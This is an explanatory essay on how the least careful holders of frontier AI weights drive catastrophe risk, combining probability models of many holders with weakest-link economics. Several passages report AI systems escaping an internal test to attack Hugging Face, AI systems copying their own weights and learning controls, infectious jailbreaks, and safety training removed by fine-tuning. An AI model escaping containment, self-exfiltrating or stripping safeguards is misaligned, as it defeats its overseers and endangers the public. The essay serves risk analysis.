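# The least careful holders of frontier AI models and the risk of catastrophe

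## What it takes to hold a frontier model, and why one careless holder might matter

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. The companies that train such models usually test them for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and try to stop people from using those abilities. But a trained model is a computer file that several organisations can have copies of, and other organisations can build models of similar power.

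Suppose ten organisations can run the same dangerous model and nine of them are careful. The world may be mostly safe because most of the organisations are careful, or it may be only as safe as the tenth makes it. If the tenth determines the risk, further effort by the other nine will reduce it very little.

### Weights and holders

The file consists of the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The chip maker AMD lists the file at about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. A frontier model is therefore easy to copy, but running it takes much more equipment.

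Most people who use frontier models are customers who never have the weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), and the developer's servers run the model and send back an answer. A *holder* is any person, company or state that has the weights and enough computing power to run them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, who compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control all your dealings with it.

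A company can keep a model entirely to itself, publish it along with its code and training data, or allow many degrees of access in between. Some developers let customers *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on new data, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights. A model past that point is an *open-weight model*. A developer can cut off a customer's access at any time, but it can't do this to someone who holds the weights.

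### Training, downloading and stealing

Training a model from scratch is the expensive way to become a holder. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Even that figure can mislead, because the final training run is a small part of the total cost. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final runs behind released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Spending has since climbed steeply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Research staff are also a large expense. An earlier Epoch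 AI study attributed 29–49% of development costs to them and 47–67% to hardware.

Matching an existing frontier model costs less than developing it did. Epoch AI points out that if most of the spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. One shortcut is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model in this way, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Distillation produces a new model with its own weights, not a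 copy of the original's, and the new model's maker decides how much safety training to give it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) describes the people who reproduce frontier models as typically independent researchers without the resources for extensive safety measures. That description no longer fits DeepSeek or Moonshot, though a late arrival may still have less to spend on safety than the company it follows.

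Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training and pays only for hardware. AMD describes a working set-up for Kimi K3 on eight of its MI355X data-centre chips. According to a user's post on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, the minimum on Nvidia hardware is eight B300 chips or sixteen of the smaller B200s. For serving many users at once, Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips, according to the hosting company Northflank. Few hobbyists own such machines, but holders can rent them. Smaller open-weight models run on a personal computer.

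How much skill a downloader needs depends on what it wants to do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish four levels:

- ordinary users, who run models with ready-made tools and do not change the weights;
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build agents around it;
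- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and expertise match those of a developer.

Tse and colleagues expect deliberate misuse of the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because these models demand so much computing power and expertise. But they add that a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, and ordinary users can then download a version they could never have made themselves. One capable and careless holder can therefore create many others. The developer cannot reverse this. Hosting platforms can delete the model, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can pass it on.

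The remaining route is theft of the closed models, which are on average still more capable than the downloadable ones. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explains that a thief would target a model's weights because they embody all the data, computing power and research that went into training. To use the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, its underlying design. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them.

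The hard part of stealing a model is getting in and getting the file out. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report, lists 38 distinct methods of attack and a range of attackers from opportunistic criminals to states. The file's size helps defenders somewhat, since several terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a short document. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But by 2024 RAND already knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

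No thefts of frontier models have been confirmed, but that is only modest reassurance because the motive to steal them has grown. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos model, which is strong at finding software vulnerabilities, so China would have to steal it to learn what it can do. He also called China's incentives mixed, since its developers compete more on reach than on peak capability. If a theft succeeded, nobody else might know that the thief had the model, and the thief would face none of the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain a company with customers.

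### Safeguards in the weights and on the server

*Safeguards* are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour. Some are part of the weights. Training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon changes its weights, so every copy starts out with the same tendency to refuse. If a developer removes hazardous texts from the training data, every copy also lacks the knowledge those texts would have supplied, although a holder can still give the model such material later.

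Other safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, checks on customers' identity, and monitoring of accounts, run on the developer's servers. Zhang writes that after launch, the developer of a hosted model can still update the filters, revoke access, watch for patterns of misuse, or shut the system down. None of these measures applies to a copy on someone else's hardware. Tse and colleagues write that once the weights are public, safety training is the only mitigation that still works, and a holder can often undo it with a little fine-tuning.

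According to CBS News, Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. It could do so because the requests passed through its own systems. If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer would have had no accounts to ban and probably would never have found out.

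The holder, rather than the developer, decides whether to install filters and monitoring, and many companies that build products on open-weight models have good reasons to do so. A holder that works without a developer's filters is not necessarily careless. When Hugging Face investigated an attack on its servers in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its work because they misclassified the analysis as an attempted attack, so it used open-weight models instead.

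### Malicious, indifferent and mistaken holders

An *outlier holder* is one far less careful than the rest. It may be malicious, indifferent or mistaken. A malicious holder, such as a terrorist group planning an attack, wants to do harm or wants something that requires harm, and treats safeguards as an obstacle. An indifferent holder doesn't want to cause harm but won't make sacrifices to prevent it, like a company that skips a month of testing to avoid delaying a launch. A mistaken holder tries to be careful but makes mistakes.

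Even leading developers have made documented mistakes. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure in July 2026, and that days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out after escaping an internal test. OpenAI had misjudged how well it had contained them. Users sometimes make much smaller mistakes, such as accidentally weakening a model's safety training when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that standard tests often fail to flag the change.

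Indifference is harder to establish from outside. In 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety testing and trained a version for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. This suggests indifference, though the two companies may have run unpublished tests or had grounds to judge the releases safe. Özcan and colleagues concede that without a common standard, outsiders can only take a developer's word.

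What might make a holder more careful depends on why they are careless. Better information could correct a mistaken holder, and the prospect of a fine might move an indifferent one, but neither would sway a malicious one. A holder must also be able to do damage, as well as willing to risk it, so a reckless holder without the computing power to run a dangerous model adds little to the risk. Zhang's six attributes for describing a potential attacker all concern means rather than motive: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

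### What a careful holder does

A holder can be much more careful at some stages than at others. Before release, care depends on which dangerous abilities a developer tests for, how hard it tries to draw them out, and whether a bad result would stop the launch. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, says it first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then opened wider access, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. A holder who downloads a model takes no part in this pre-release work and depends on whatever testing the developer did.

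A holder's caution in deployment covers who may use the model, what the holder filters and logs, and how quickly the holder acts on signs of trouble.

Holders also differ in how willing they are to run *autonomous agents*, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses two common restraints. A holder can require human approval for important actions or confine the agent to a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what it can reach. But approval slows the work down, and people tend to trust the system more than they should. A sandboxed agent cannot do jobs that require it to act in the outside world. A holder in a hurry therefore has a reason to loosen both restraints.

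OpenAI's record shows that a company can be much more careful in one of these ways than in another. It stress-tested gpt-oss before publishing it, but a year later its models broke out of an internal test.

### The weakest-link claim and its rivals

The *weakest-link claim* is that, among the holders able to cause a catastrophe with an AI model, the probability of catastrophe depends only on how careful the least careful one is. On this view, extra care by the others does not lower that probability. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the risks from a model spread internationally and irreversibly once its weights are out, so the least careful holder could be in any country and still endanger people in others.

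A rival claim is that the number of holders determines the risk. Even a conscientious holder has some chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, so the risk grows as more holders are added. Another claim is that the danger lies with whoever has the strongest model and the most computing power to run it, because weaker systems either cannot cause a catastrophe or can be handled by defences.

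The three claims have different implications for the ten organisations. Suppose the careless tenth becomes as careful as the other nine. If the risk depends on the weakest link, it drops to the level of whichever organisation is now the least careful. If it depends on the number of holders, it drops only slightly, because there are still ten. Suppose instead that an eleventh organisation, as careful as the best of the ten, obtains the same weights. The weakest-link claim then implies that the risk stays the same, whereas the claim about numbers implies that it rises. The claim about the most capable holder applies only when the organisations have different models, so suppose the careless tenth has last year's model and a careful rival has this year's. The weakest-link claim still implies that the tenth matters most, while the capability claim implies that the rival does.

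## How the number of holders and the spread in their care set the total risk

Elementary probability turns the three claims about the ten organisations into numbers. Let p₁ be the chance that the first organisation causes a catastrophe in a given year, p₂ the second organisation's chance, and so on up to pₙ, where n is the number of holders. The first organisation gets through the year without a catastrophe with probability 1 − p₁. If the holders are independent, so that a catastrophe at one makes a catastrophe at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all of them get through the year is the product of these terms. The rest is the risk:

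Chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Nobody knows these probabilities for real holders of AI models, so the figures in the examples are only illustrative.

Suppose that nine of the ten organisations each run a 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year and the careless tenth runs a 5% risk. The chance that all ten get through the year without a catastrophe is 0.999⁹ × 0.95, or about 94.1%, which leaves a total risk of 5.9%. Under the weakest-link claim, the total would be 5%, which is close. Halving the risk at all nine careful organisations lowers the total only to 5.4%, while halving it at the tenth alone lowers the total to 3.4%.

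Now suppose there are 1,000 holders, each as careful as the nine. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even with no outlier. Under the weakest-link claim, it would be 0.1%. If the 5% outlier joined this group, the total would rise only to 65%. If instead all 1,000 holders halved their risk, the total would drop from 63% to 39%.

The total risk is at least the riskiest holder's own risk and at most the sum of all the holders' risks. The weakest-link claim is accurate when the total is close to the riskiest holder's own risk, which requires the other holders' combined risk to be small.

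### Adding up hazard rates

For periods other than a year it is easier to work with the *hazard rate*, a holder's chance per unit of time of causing a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The hazard rates of independent holders add up. Summing them over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and then:

Chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is the constant 2.718. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses this form to model competing AI companies that share the risk of one catastrophe. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The probability is slightly lower than the sum because the sum also counts months that would come after the catastrophe.

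Each of the nine careful organisations has a hazard rate of about 0.001 a year. The careless one has a rate of about 0.051, as much as 51 careful ones combined, and contributes 85% of the total rate of 0.060. If nothing changed for ten years, the cumulative hazard would reach 0.60 and the chance of a catastrophe would be 45%.

Biosafety researchers have used the same arithmetic with measured rates. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) estimated how likely a dangerous flu virus was to escape from one of the laboratories that wanted to work with it. A US government report had documented four undetected or unreported infections of laboratory workers in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one escape. At a more pessimistic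 rate of 2.4%, taken from an official risk assessment for a planned facility in Kansas, the chance is 91%. A hundred laboratories working for one year would run the same risk as ten working for ten, since only the number of laboratory-years matters. Ten laboratories was a modest assumption, since 14 were doing such work on bird flu by 2017, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. At the lower rate, 14 laboratories would have a 24% chance of at least one escape in ten years.

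Estimates of this kind need a record of past failures, and there is none for AI catastrophes. They also tend to assume that unobserved holders resemble the observed ones. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts from an estimate that accidents in US research have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. It doubles this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four on the assumption that the United States does a quarter of the relevant research. The result is a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Multiplying by four works only if laboratories elsewhere are, on average, about as careful as American ones. If one of them is very careless, the true risk could be far higher than the estimate.

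A holder's hazard rate depends on its models' capability as well as its care. In Gan's model, a company's hazard rises with the capability of its AI and with how fast it trains a stronger one, and falls as safety research accumulates. In the baseline scenario, which Gan offers as an illustration rather than an estimate, three quarters of the hazard in an 18-month burst of progress comes in the last three months, when the AI is most capable. The least careful holder may therefore not be the riskiest.

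How much a new holder raises the total risk depends on whether its hazard adds to that of the existing holders. Gan tries two assumptions. Under the first, each company has its own fixed hazard for a given pace of research, and the combined risk rises as the number of companies goes from one to five, even though each may do less research. Under the second, a fixed total hazard is divided among the companies, so a newcomer adds risk only by making the others hurry. Someone who downloads an existing model fits the first assumption better, because the existing holders still have the model.

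Adding holders might also raise each holder's own rate, an effect the formula leaves out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that if more actors can do frontier development, a pause becomes harder to coordinate and the risk of losing control of AI rises.

### When one holder carries most of the hazard

The worst holder matters more when it is much riskier than the rest. If ten holders are ranked from riskiest to safest, and each is k times as risky as the next, the worst holder's share of the total hazard is (1 − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k¹⁰).

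| k | How many times as risky the worst holder is as the safest | Worst holder's share of the total hazard | Fall in the total if the worst holder halves its hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 5 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 512 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 1 billion | 90% | 45% |

In this pattern, one holder accounts for half the hazard only if it is about 500 times as risky as the safest of the ten. That difference is large but not absurd if the group includes both a cautious company and a criminal gang. A smaller spread still concentrates the hazard among a few holders. With k at 1.2, the three riskiest of the ten account for half of it.

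When k is 2, adding any number of further holders, each half as risky as the one before, would leave the worst holder's share of the total hazard at 50%, because their combined hazard is almost nothing. Adding a second holder as risky as the worst would cut that share to a third and raise the total hazard by half. The number of holders is therefore a poor guide to the total risk without some idea of how risky they are.

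### Thin and heavy tails

Real holders do not arrive in such an orderly sequence, so a more realistic model draws each new holder's hazard rate at random from the same distribution. The riskiest holders are in the distribution's *tail*, its extreme end. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as people's heights, extreme values are so rare that no single one affects the total much. A single extreme value in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as wealth, can be as large as thousands of ordinary ones combined.

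As the number of draws grows, the largest term's share of the sum shrinks to zero if and only if the distribution has a finite mean, as O'Brien proved in 1980. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (Nguyen, 2018) reviews mathematical results on this share for use in wireless networks, where the strongest signal is the useful one and all the others are interference.

The reason is clearest when the number of holders keeps growing. If the distribution of hazard has a finite mean, the average hazard per holder approaches a fixed value, so twice as many holders carry about twice the total hazard. The worst holder's hazard also rises, but more slowly than the total, so its share shrinks. If the mean is infinite, the average never settles. However many holders there already are, another eventually arrives whose hazard is comparable to that of all the earlier ones combined.

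In a *power-law* distribution, the fraction of holders with a hazard above x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is below 1, the mean is infinite, and Nguyen reports that the ratio of the total to its largest term averages 1/(1 − α) once there are very many terms. The total is then on average only twice the worst holder's hazard if α is 0.5, and ten times if α is 0.9. In the limiting case, where the tail is so heavy that doubling x hardly reduces the fraction of holders above it, the largest term makes up nearly the whole sum. This is a 1952 result of Darling's that Pavlenkov (2026) restates and extends in *Subsequential Version of Breiman's Conjecture*. The weakest-link claim would then be almost exactly right for any large number of holders.

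An infinite mean is a strange property for a hazard. A yearly probability cannot exceed 1, so its mean is always finite. A hazard rate has no upper limit, but very high rates differ only in whether the catastrophe comes within days or within hours. O'Brien's theorem also describes what happens as the number of holders grows without limit, whereas the number of frontier holders may stay small for some time. Among ten or fifty holders, one can easily account for most of the total risk even if the mean is finite. The worst holder's share can also shrink slowly as the number of holders grows. For a power law with α = 1.5, which has a finite mean, a thousandfold increase in holders cuts that holder's typical share only about tenfold.

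Careless holders as a group can still matter even when the worst single holder no longer does. If the ten organisations become a thousand, with 900 each running a 0.1% risk and 100 each running a 5% risk, each careless organisation accounts for less than 1% of the total hazard. The one careless organisation among the original ten accounted for 85%, and the hundred careless ones together still do. A regulator who reformed only the worst of them would achieve almost nothing, and one who concentrated on the careful 900 would not achieve much more.

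If hazards follow a power law and a group of holders proves much more dangerous than its size would suggest, the most likely explanation is one very dangerous member. Wealth works similarly: if a hundred people in a room are far richer than usual, there is probably a billionaire among them, whereas if they weigh far more than usual, many of them are probably somewhat heavy. Pinelis (2021), in *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand*, proves for a range of power laws that when a sum is extremely large, the chance that just one term is responsible is close to 1. *Probabilities of large values for sums of i.i.d. non-negative random variables* (2021) notes that the largest term can dominate in this way even when the mean is finite.

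### Sotos's model of civilisations

The physician John Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the at-least-one formula to the survival of civilisations. He wanted to know whether civilisations that master biotechnology destroy themselves soon afterwards, which might explain why astronomers have found no alien civilisations. In his model, each of E entities (individuals, groups or states) controls a means of ending civilisation and has a probability P per year of setting it off, on purpose or by accident. Civilisation ends the first time this happens, so its chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey).

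From this Sotos derives an upper limit of 1/(EP) years on a civilisation's expected lifetime, where E is the number of entities with the means to end it and P is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. Half of such civilisations would have ended within about 0.7/(EP) years. Both figures depend only on the product of E and P, so if a thousand times as many entities obtain the means, each must become a thousand times less likely to use it, or the expected lifetime shrinks.

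When Sotos wrote, he estimated that about two people had the means to end civilisation, the leaders of the United States and Russia, who controlled nuclear arsenals. For civilisation to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, each leader's chance of ending it could be at most 0.035% a year. To see how many more people biotechnology might add, he counted the names on scientific papers about genetic techniques over eight years and found about 180,000 with five papers or more. If new inventions gave 10,000 people the means, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the total risk would reach 1% in about ten years and 50% in about 700. He also imagined a million hospital workers who engineer viruses every day to treat cancer. Keeping the total risk to 1% over ten years would then require each worker's chance of ending civilisation to be below one in a billion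 per year, which he thought might be impossible "given human nature".

These results depend on the value chosen for P, which Sotos had no data to estimate. The mathematics would be the same for AI, but E would include only holders who could end civilisation with their model, a much stricter condition than having the weights. Defences lower E, because Sotos stops counting an entity once its weapon no longer works.

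The model gives every entity the same P. Sotos argues that this makes his results a best case, since variation around the same average lowers the chance of survival. He is right about entities that differ from one another, but the effect is usually small. If the ten organisations all ran their average risk of 0.59% a year, the total would be 5.7% instead of 5.9%. A uniform P therefore gives a reasonable total but hides that one organisation accounts for most of it. Sotos also considers the extreme case of someone who acquires the technology specifically to end civilisation. That entity's P is 1, so nothing the others do makes any difference, and the weakest-link claim is exactly true.

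Sotos's main model also keeps E constant, although he calculates that if E grew by 1% a year, a median lifetime of 600 years would fall to about 190. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in an unfinished draft, object that dangerous technologies get cheaper and reach ever more people. Their basic example has 100 agents, each with a one-in-100,000 chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, and the total risk takes about 3,000 years to reach 95%. They then start with one such agent and let the number grow by about 65% a year. By their calculation, the risk is 1.4% after ten years and 99% after twenty, and they call the years in between a "dangerous decade".

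The formula overstates how fast the risk rises, because it treats the final number of agents as present from the start. Adding up the hazard year by year gives a risk of about 36% after twenty years. The risk still rises steeply, but later, from 3.5% in year 15 to over 99% in year 25. If the number of holders grew at that rate, a long period without a catastrophe would be poor evidence of safety.

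### Holders that do not fail independently

Multiplying the holders' chances of getting through the year is valid only if they fail independently. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) consider the related question of how a developer that runs a great many AI systems could show that none of them is likely to cause a catastrophe. They reject the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the chance that at least one of n equal, independent risks occurs, partly because a developer may see a failed attempt and respond to it.

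Their simplified example is a developer that withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one making a competent attempt at something catastrophic, such as copying its own weights out of the company. A catastrophe then happens only if some attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If attempts keep coming and each is independent of the others, the probability of this is:

P(succeeds) ÷ [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

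Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, a 20% chance of being discovered and a 79% chance of failing unnoticed. If discovery stops further attempts, the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%, however many are made. Without any response to discovery, a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Clymer and colleagues add that the attempts are not quite independent, because an AI system that fails unnoticed may learn something about the controls and do better next time.

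This objection applies only partly to separate holders, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. After a public near miss, other holders may become more careful and governments may strengthen defences, which could lower the hazard rates. Sotos's model leaves out near misses, so it overstates the risk wherever people learn from them. But a holder that operates in secret, such as a thief with stolen weights, would have a strong reason to hide its failures.

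Holders can also fail together. Everyone who downloads the same model gets the same flaws, and people who reason from the same evidence may make the same error of judgement. Suppose the 0.1% risk for each of the 1,000 holders comes entirely from one possible flaw in a model they share. There is a 10% chance that the flaw exists, in which case each holder has a 1% chance of a catastrophe that year. Otherwise there is no danger. Each holder's risk is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10%, instead of the 63% it would be if the risks were independent. The expected number of catastrophes is one in both cases, because the shared flaw, if it exists, would lead to about ten on average.

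In this example, the number of holders and the spread in their care matter much less than the original developer's work. Cutting the number of holders from 1,000 to 500 would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 9.9%, but the chance would fall to zero if the developer found and repaired the flaw before release.

Shared uncertainty of this kind also limits Sotos's claim that a uniform P is the best case. If every entity has the same P but its value is unknown, long survival is more likely than if P were known to equal its average, because P might be very low for everybody.

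Simultaneous failures are especially dangerous because there is no time to respond to one before the others occur. Clymer and colleagues consider AI systems that all launch cyberattacks at once, so that a developer cannot tighten its controls between attempts. They also describe an infectious *jailbreak*, an input that makes a model ignore its safeguards and pass the same input on to other models. One defence they propose is to ensure that AI systems have different weaknesses, which is hard for holders who all run copies of one model.

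Within a single holder, by contrast, a shared cause of failure raises the risk. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time, both fail together 0.01% of the time when they are independent, but up to 1% of the time when the same fault disables both. The first official estimate for the Kansas laboratory was a roughly 70% chance of an escape over 50 years, which the US Department of Homeland Security later lowered to 0.11%. A National Research Council committee, quoted by Klotz and Sylvester, rejected the new figure, partly for its "inappropriate treatment of dependencies". An AI company could make a similar mistake by counting its filters and its monitoring as independent barriers when both rely on the same model to recognise trouble.

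## Why careful developers may lower their standards to match the least careful

The calculations so far used a fixed level of risk for each holder, but holders choose how careful to be, and their choices may depend on what the others do. If a careless holder makes everyone else's precautions look pointless, the others may drop them. If all nine careful organisations became as careless as the tenth, the total risk would rise from 5.9% to 40% a year.

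Economists study such choices as a problem of *public goods*, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. People often contribute too little to a public good because they hope to *free-ride*, or benefit from what others contribute. The strength of that temptation depends on how individual contributions combine.

### Three ways for efforts to combine

Economists had traditionally assumed that individual contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described other possibilities. In his example, every citizen of a low-lying island decides how strong a dike to build on their own land. The sea breaks through at the weakest stretch and floods the whole island. Under this *weakest-link rule*, the shared level of safety equals the lowest level of care among the participants.

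If the citizens instead all piled earth onto one wall, its strength would depend on the sum of their work. This is the *total-effort rule*. Under the *best-shot rule*, only the greatest single effort counts, as when a city has several walls and attackers must get over the highest. A vaccine against an engineered virus is similar, since one laboratory's success can protect everybody.

Free-riding is hardest under the weakest-link rule, because a citizen who builds a low dike floods their own house too. Hirshleifer concluded that people underprovide a public good less under this rule than when contributions add up, and more under the best-shot rule. He thought this might explain why people behave unselfishly in disasters, when the community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. The conclusion is less reassuring if some citizens care much less about floods than others, because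 they have less reason to build high dikes.

### Varian's model of effort

The economist Hal Varian worked out what happens when the participants differ. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, considers two parties who maintain a computer system together. Party 1 chooses an effort x₁, which costs it c₁ per unit, and receives a benefit v₁ if the system works. Party 2 has its own x₂, c₂ and v₂. Party 1's expected payoff is:

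P(F(x₁, x₂)) × v₁ − c₁x₁

F combines the two efforts by taking their minimum, sum or maximum. P, the probability that the system works, rises with F but with diminishing returns.

Suppose first that party 1's effort alone determined the system's reliability. Party 1 would add effort until the cost of one more unit equaled its expected benefit. This preferred level, x̄₁, is higher when the benefit is large relative to the cost of effort.

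Under the weakest-link rule, party 1 also has to consider what party 2 does. If party 2's effort is below x̄₁, party 1 does best to match it exactly. Any more would cost money without raising the minimum, and any less would lower the minimum while effort is still worth its cost. If party 2's effort is above x̄₁, party 1 stops at x̄₁. Its best response is therefore:

x₁ = min(x₂, x̄₁)

Party 2 reasons in the same way. Neither party would gain by changing its effort alone whenever their efforts are equal and no higher than the smaller of x̄₁ and x̄₂. Every such pair of efforts is an equilibrium, including the one in which neither party does anything. Both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most effort, so Varian takes it as the likely outcome. Reliability then depends on the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost.

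Invented numbers for the ten organisations illustrate this. Suppose effort x produces reliability P(x) = 1 − e^(−x). A party acting alone would then choose a reliability of 1 − c/v, where v is the value it places on safety and c is the cost of a unit of effort. Nine organisations value safety at 20 times the cost of a unit of effort, so each would choose 95%. The tenth values it at only twice the cost and would choose 50%. Under the weakest-link rule, all ten get at most 50%. The nine still value safety as much as before, but effort beyond the tenth's level would gain them nothing. Under the total-effort or best-shot rule, careful organisations would still supply all the effort needed for 95%, and the tenth would free-ride.

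The ten would do best as a group at a reliability of about 90%. The tenth would lose from the extra effort, but the other nine together would gain nearly seven times what it lost, so they could afford to pay it to be careful. A legal standard of care could have a similar effect, as Varian shows.

Even if a terrorist group has a dangerous AI model, developers still have reason to take precautions, because they could also cause catastrophes of their own. A strict weakest-link rule ignores this. Under that rule, a malicious holder that gets no benefit from safety puts in no effort, so the only equilibrium is for everybody else to put in none either.

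### Differences in cost matter more than numbers

Varian also finds that when parties' costs differ, adding more parties tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer might have the highest cost so far, and a total-effort system more reliable, because a newcomer might have the lowest. When all the parties are identical, adding more of them changes nothing in either case.

Suppose that each party values safety at 1 and draws its cost per unit of effort at random from between 0.05 and 0.5. With the same formula for P, these are the average reliabilities in the best equilibrium:

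| Number of parties | Weakest-link rule, costs differ | Total-effort rule, costs differ | Either rule, all have the average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 80% | 72.5% |
| 10 | 54% | 91% | 72.5% |
| 100 | 50% | 95% | 72.5% |

Under the weakest-link rule, the damage comes from differences in developers' costs. Adding developers matters only because it makes it more likely that one of them has extreme costs, and most of the fall in standards happens with the first few newcomers.

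Varian's result assumes that only the lowest level of care affects the risk, so it is not evidence that having many AI holders is harmless. The earlier finding that 1,000 equally careful holders could run a 63% risk between them comes from the at-least-one formula, which counts every holder's separate chance of causing a catastrophe.

Matching a careless rival makes sense when safety depends only on the least careful holder, but much less when each holder can cause a separate disaster. Under the at-least-one formula, which covers the second case, if a rival runs a 5% risk, a developer that cuts its own risk by one percentage point raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.95 points. The rival's risk reduces the value of the precaution by only a twentieth, and would have to be 50% to reduce it by half.

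### What people do in weakest-link experiments

The first laboratory tests were encouraging. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (1987) compared all three rules and found the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, as the theory predicts. The results were clearest when people took turns choosing. When they chose simultaneously, they got only part of the way to the ideal. In Varian's model, taking turns helps because whoever goes first can safely choose a high effort, up to the level the other party will match.

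Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil got much worse results in 1990 with groups of 14 to 16 students. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. In dollars, a student earned:

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. After each round, the experimenters announced the lowest effort anyone had chosen. The students' choices varied widely at first, but within ten rounds 72% had dropped to 1.

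The players understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose the maximum in the first round and 96% did by the fifth. When effort cost money again, 84% were choosing the minimum within five rounds.

These students all had the same costs and benefits, so in Varian's model the size of the group should not have mattered. It mattered because they could not be sure of reaching the best equilibrium. Suppose a student expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 pays on average only if there is at least a 50% chance that all of them choose 7. A student in a pair therefore needs to be 50% confident that the other person will choose 7, while a student in a group of 16 needs to be about 95.5% confident in each of the 15 others.

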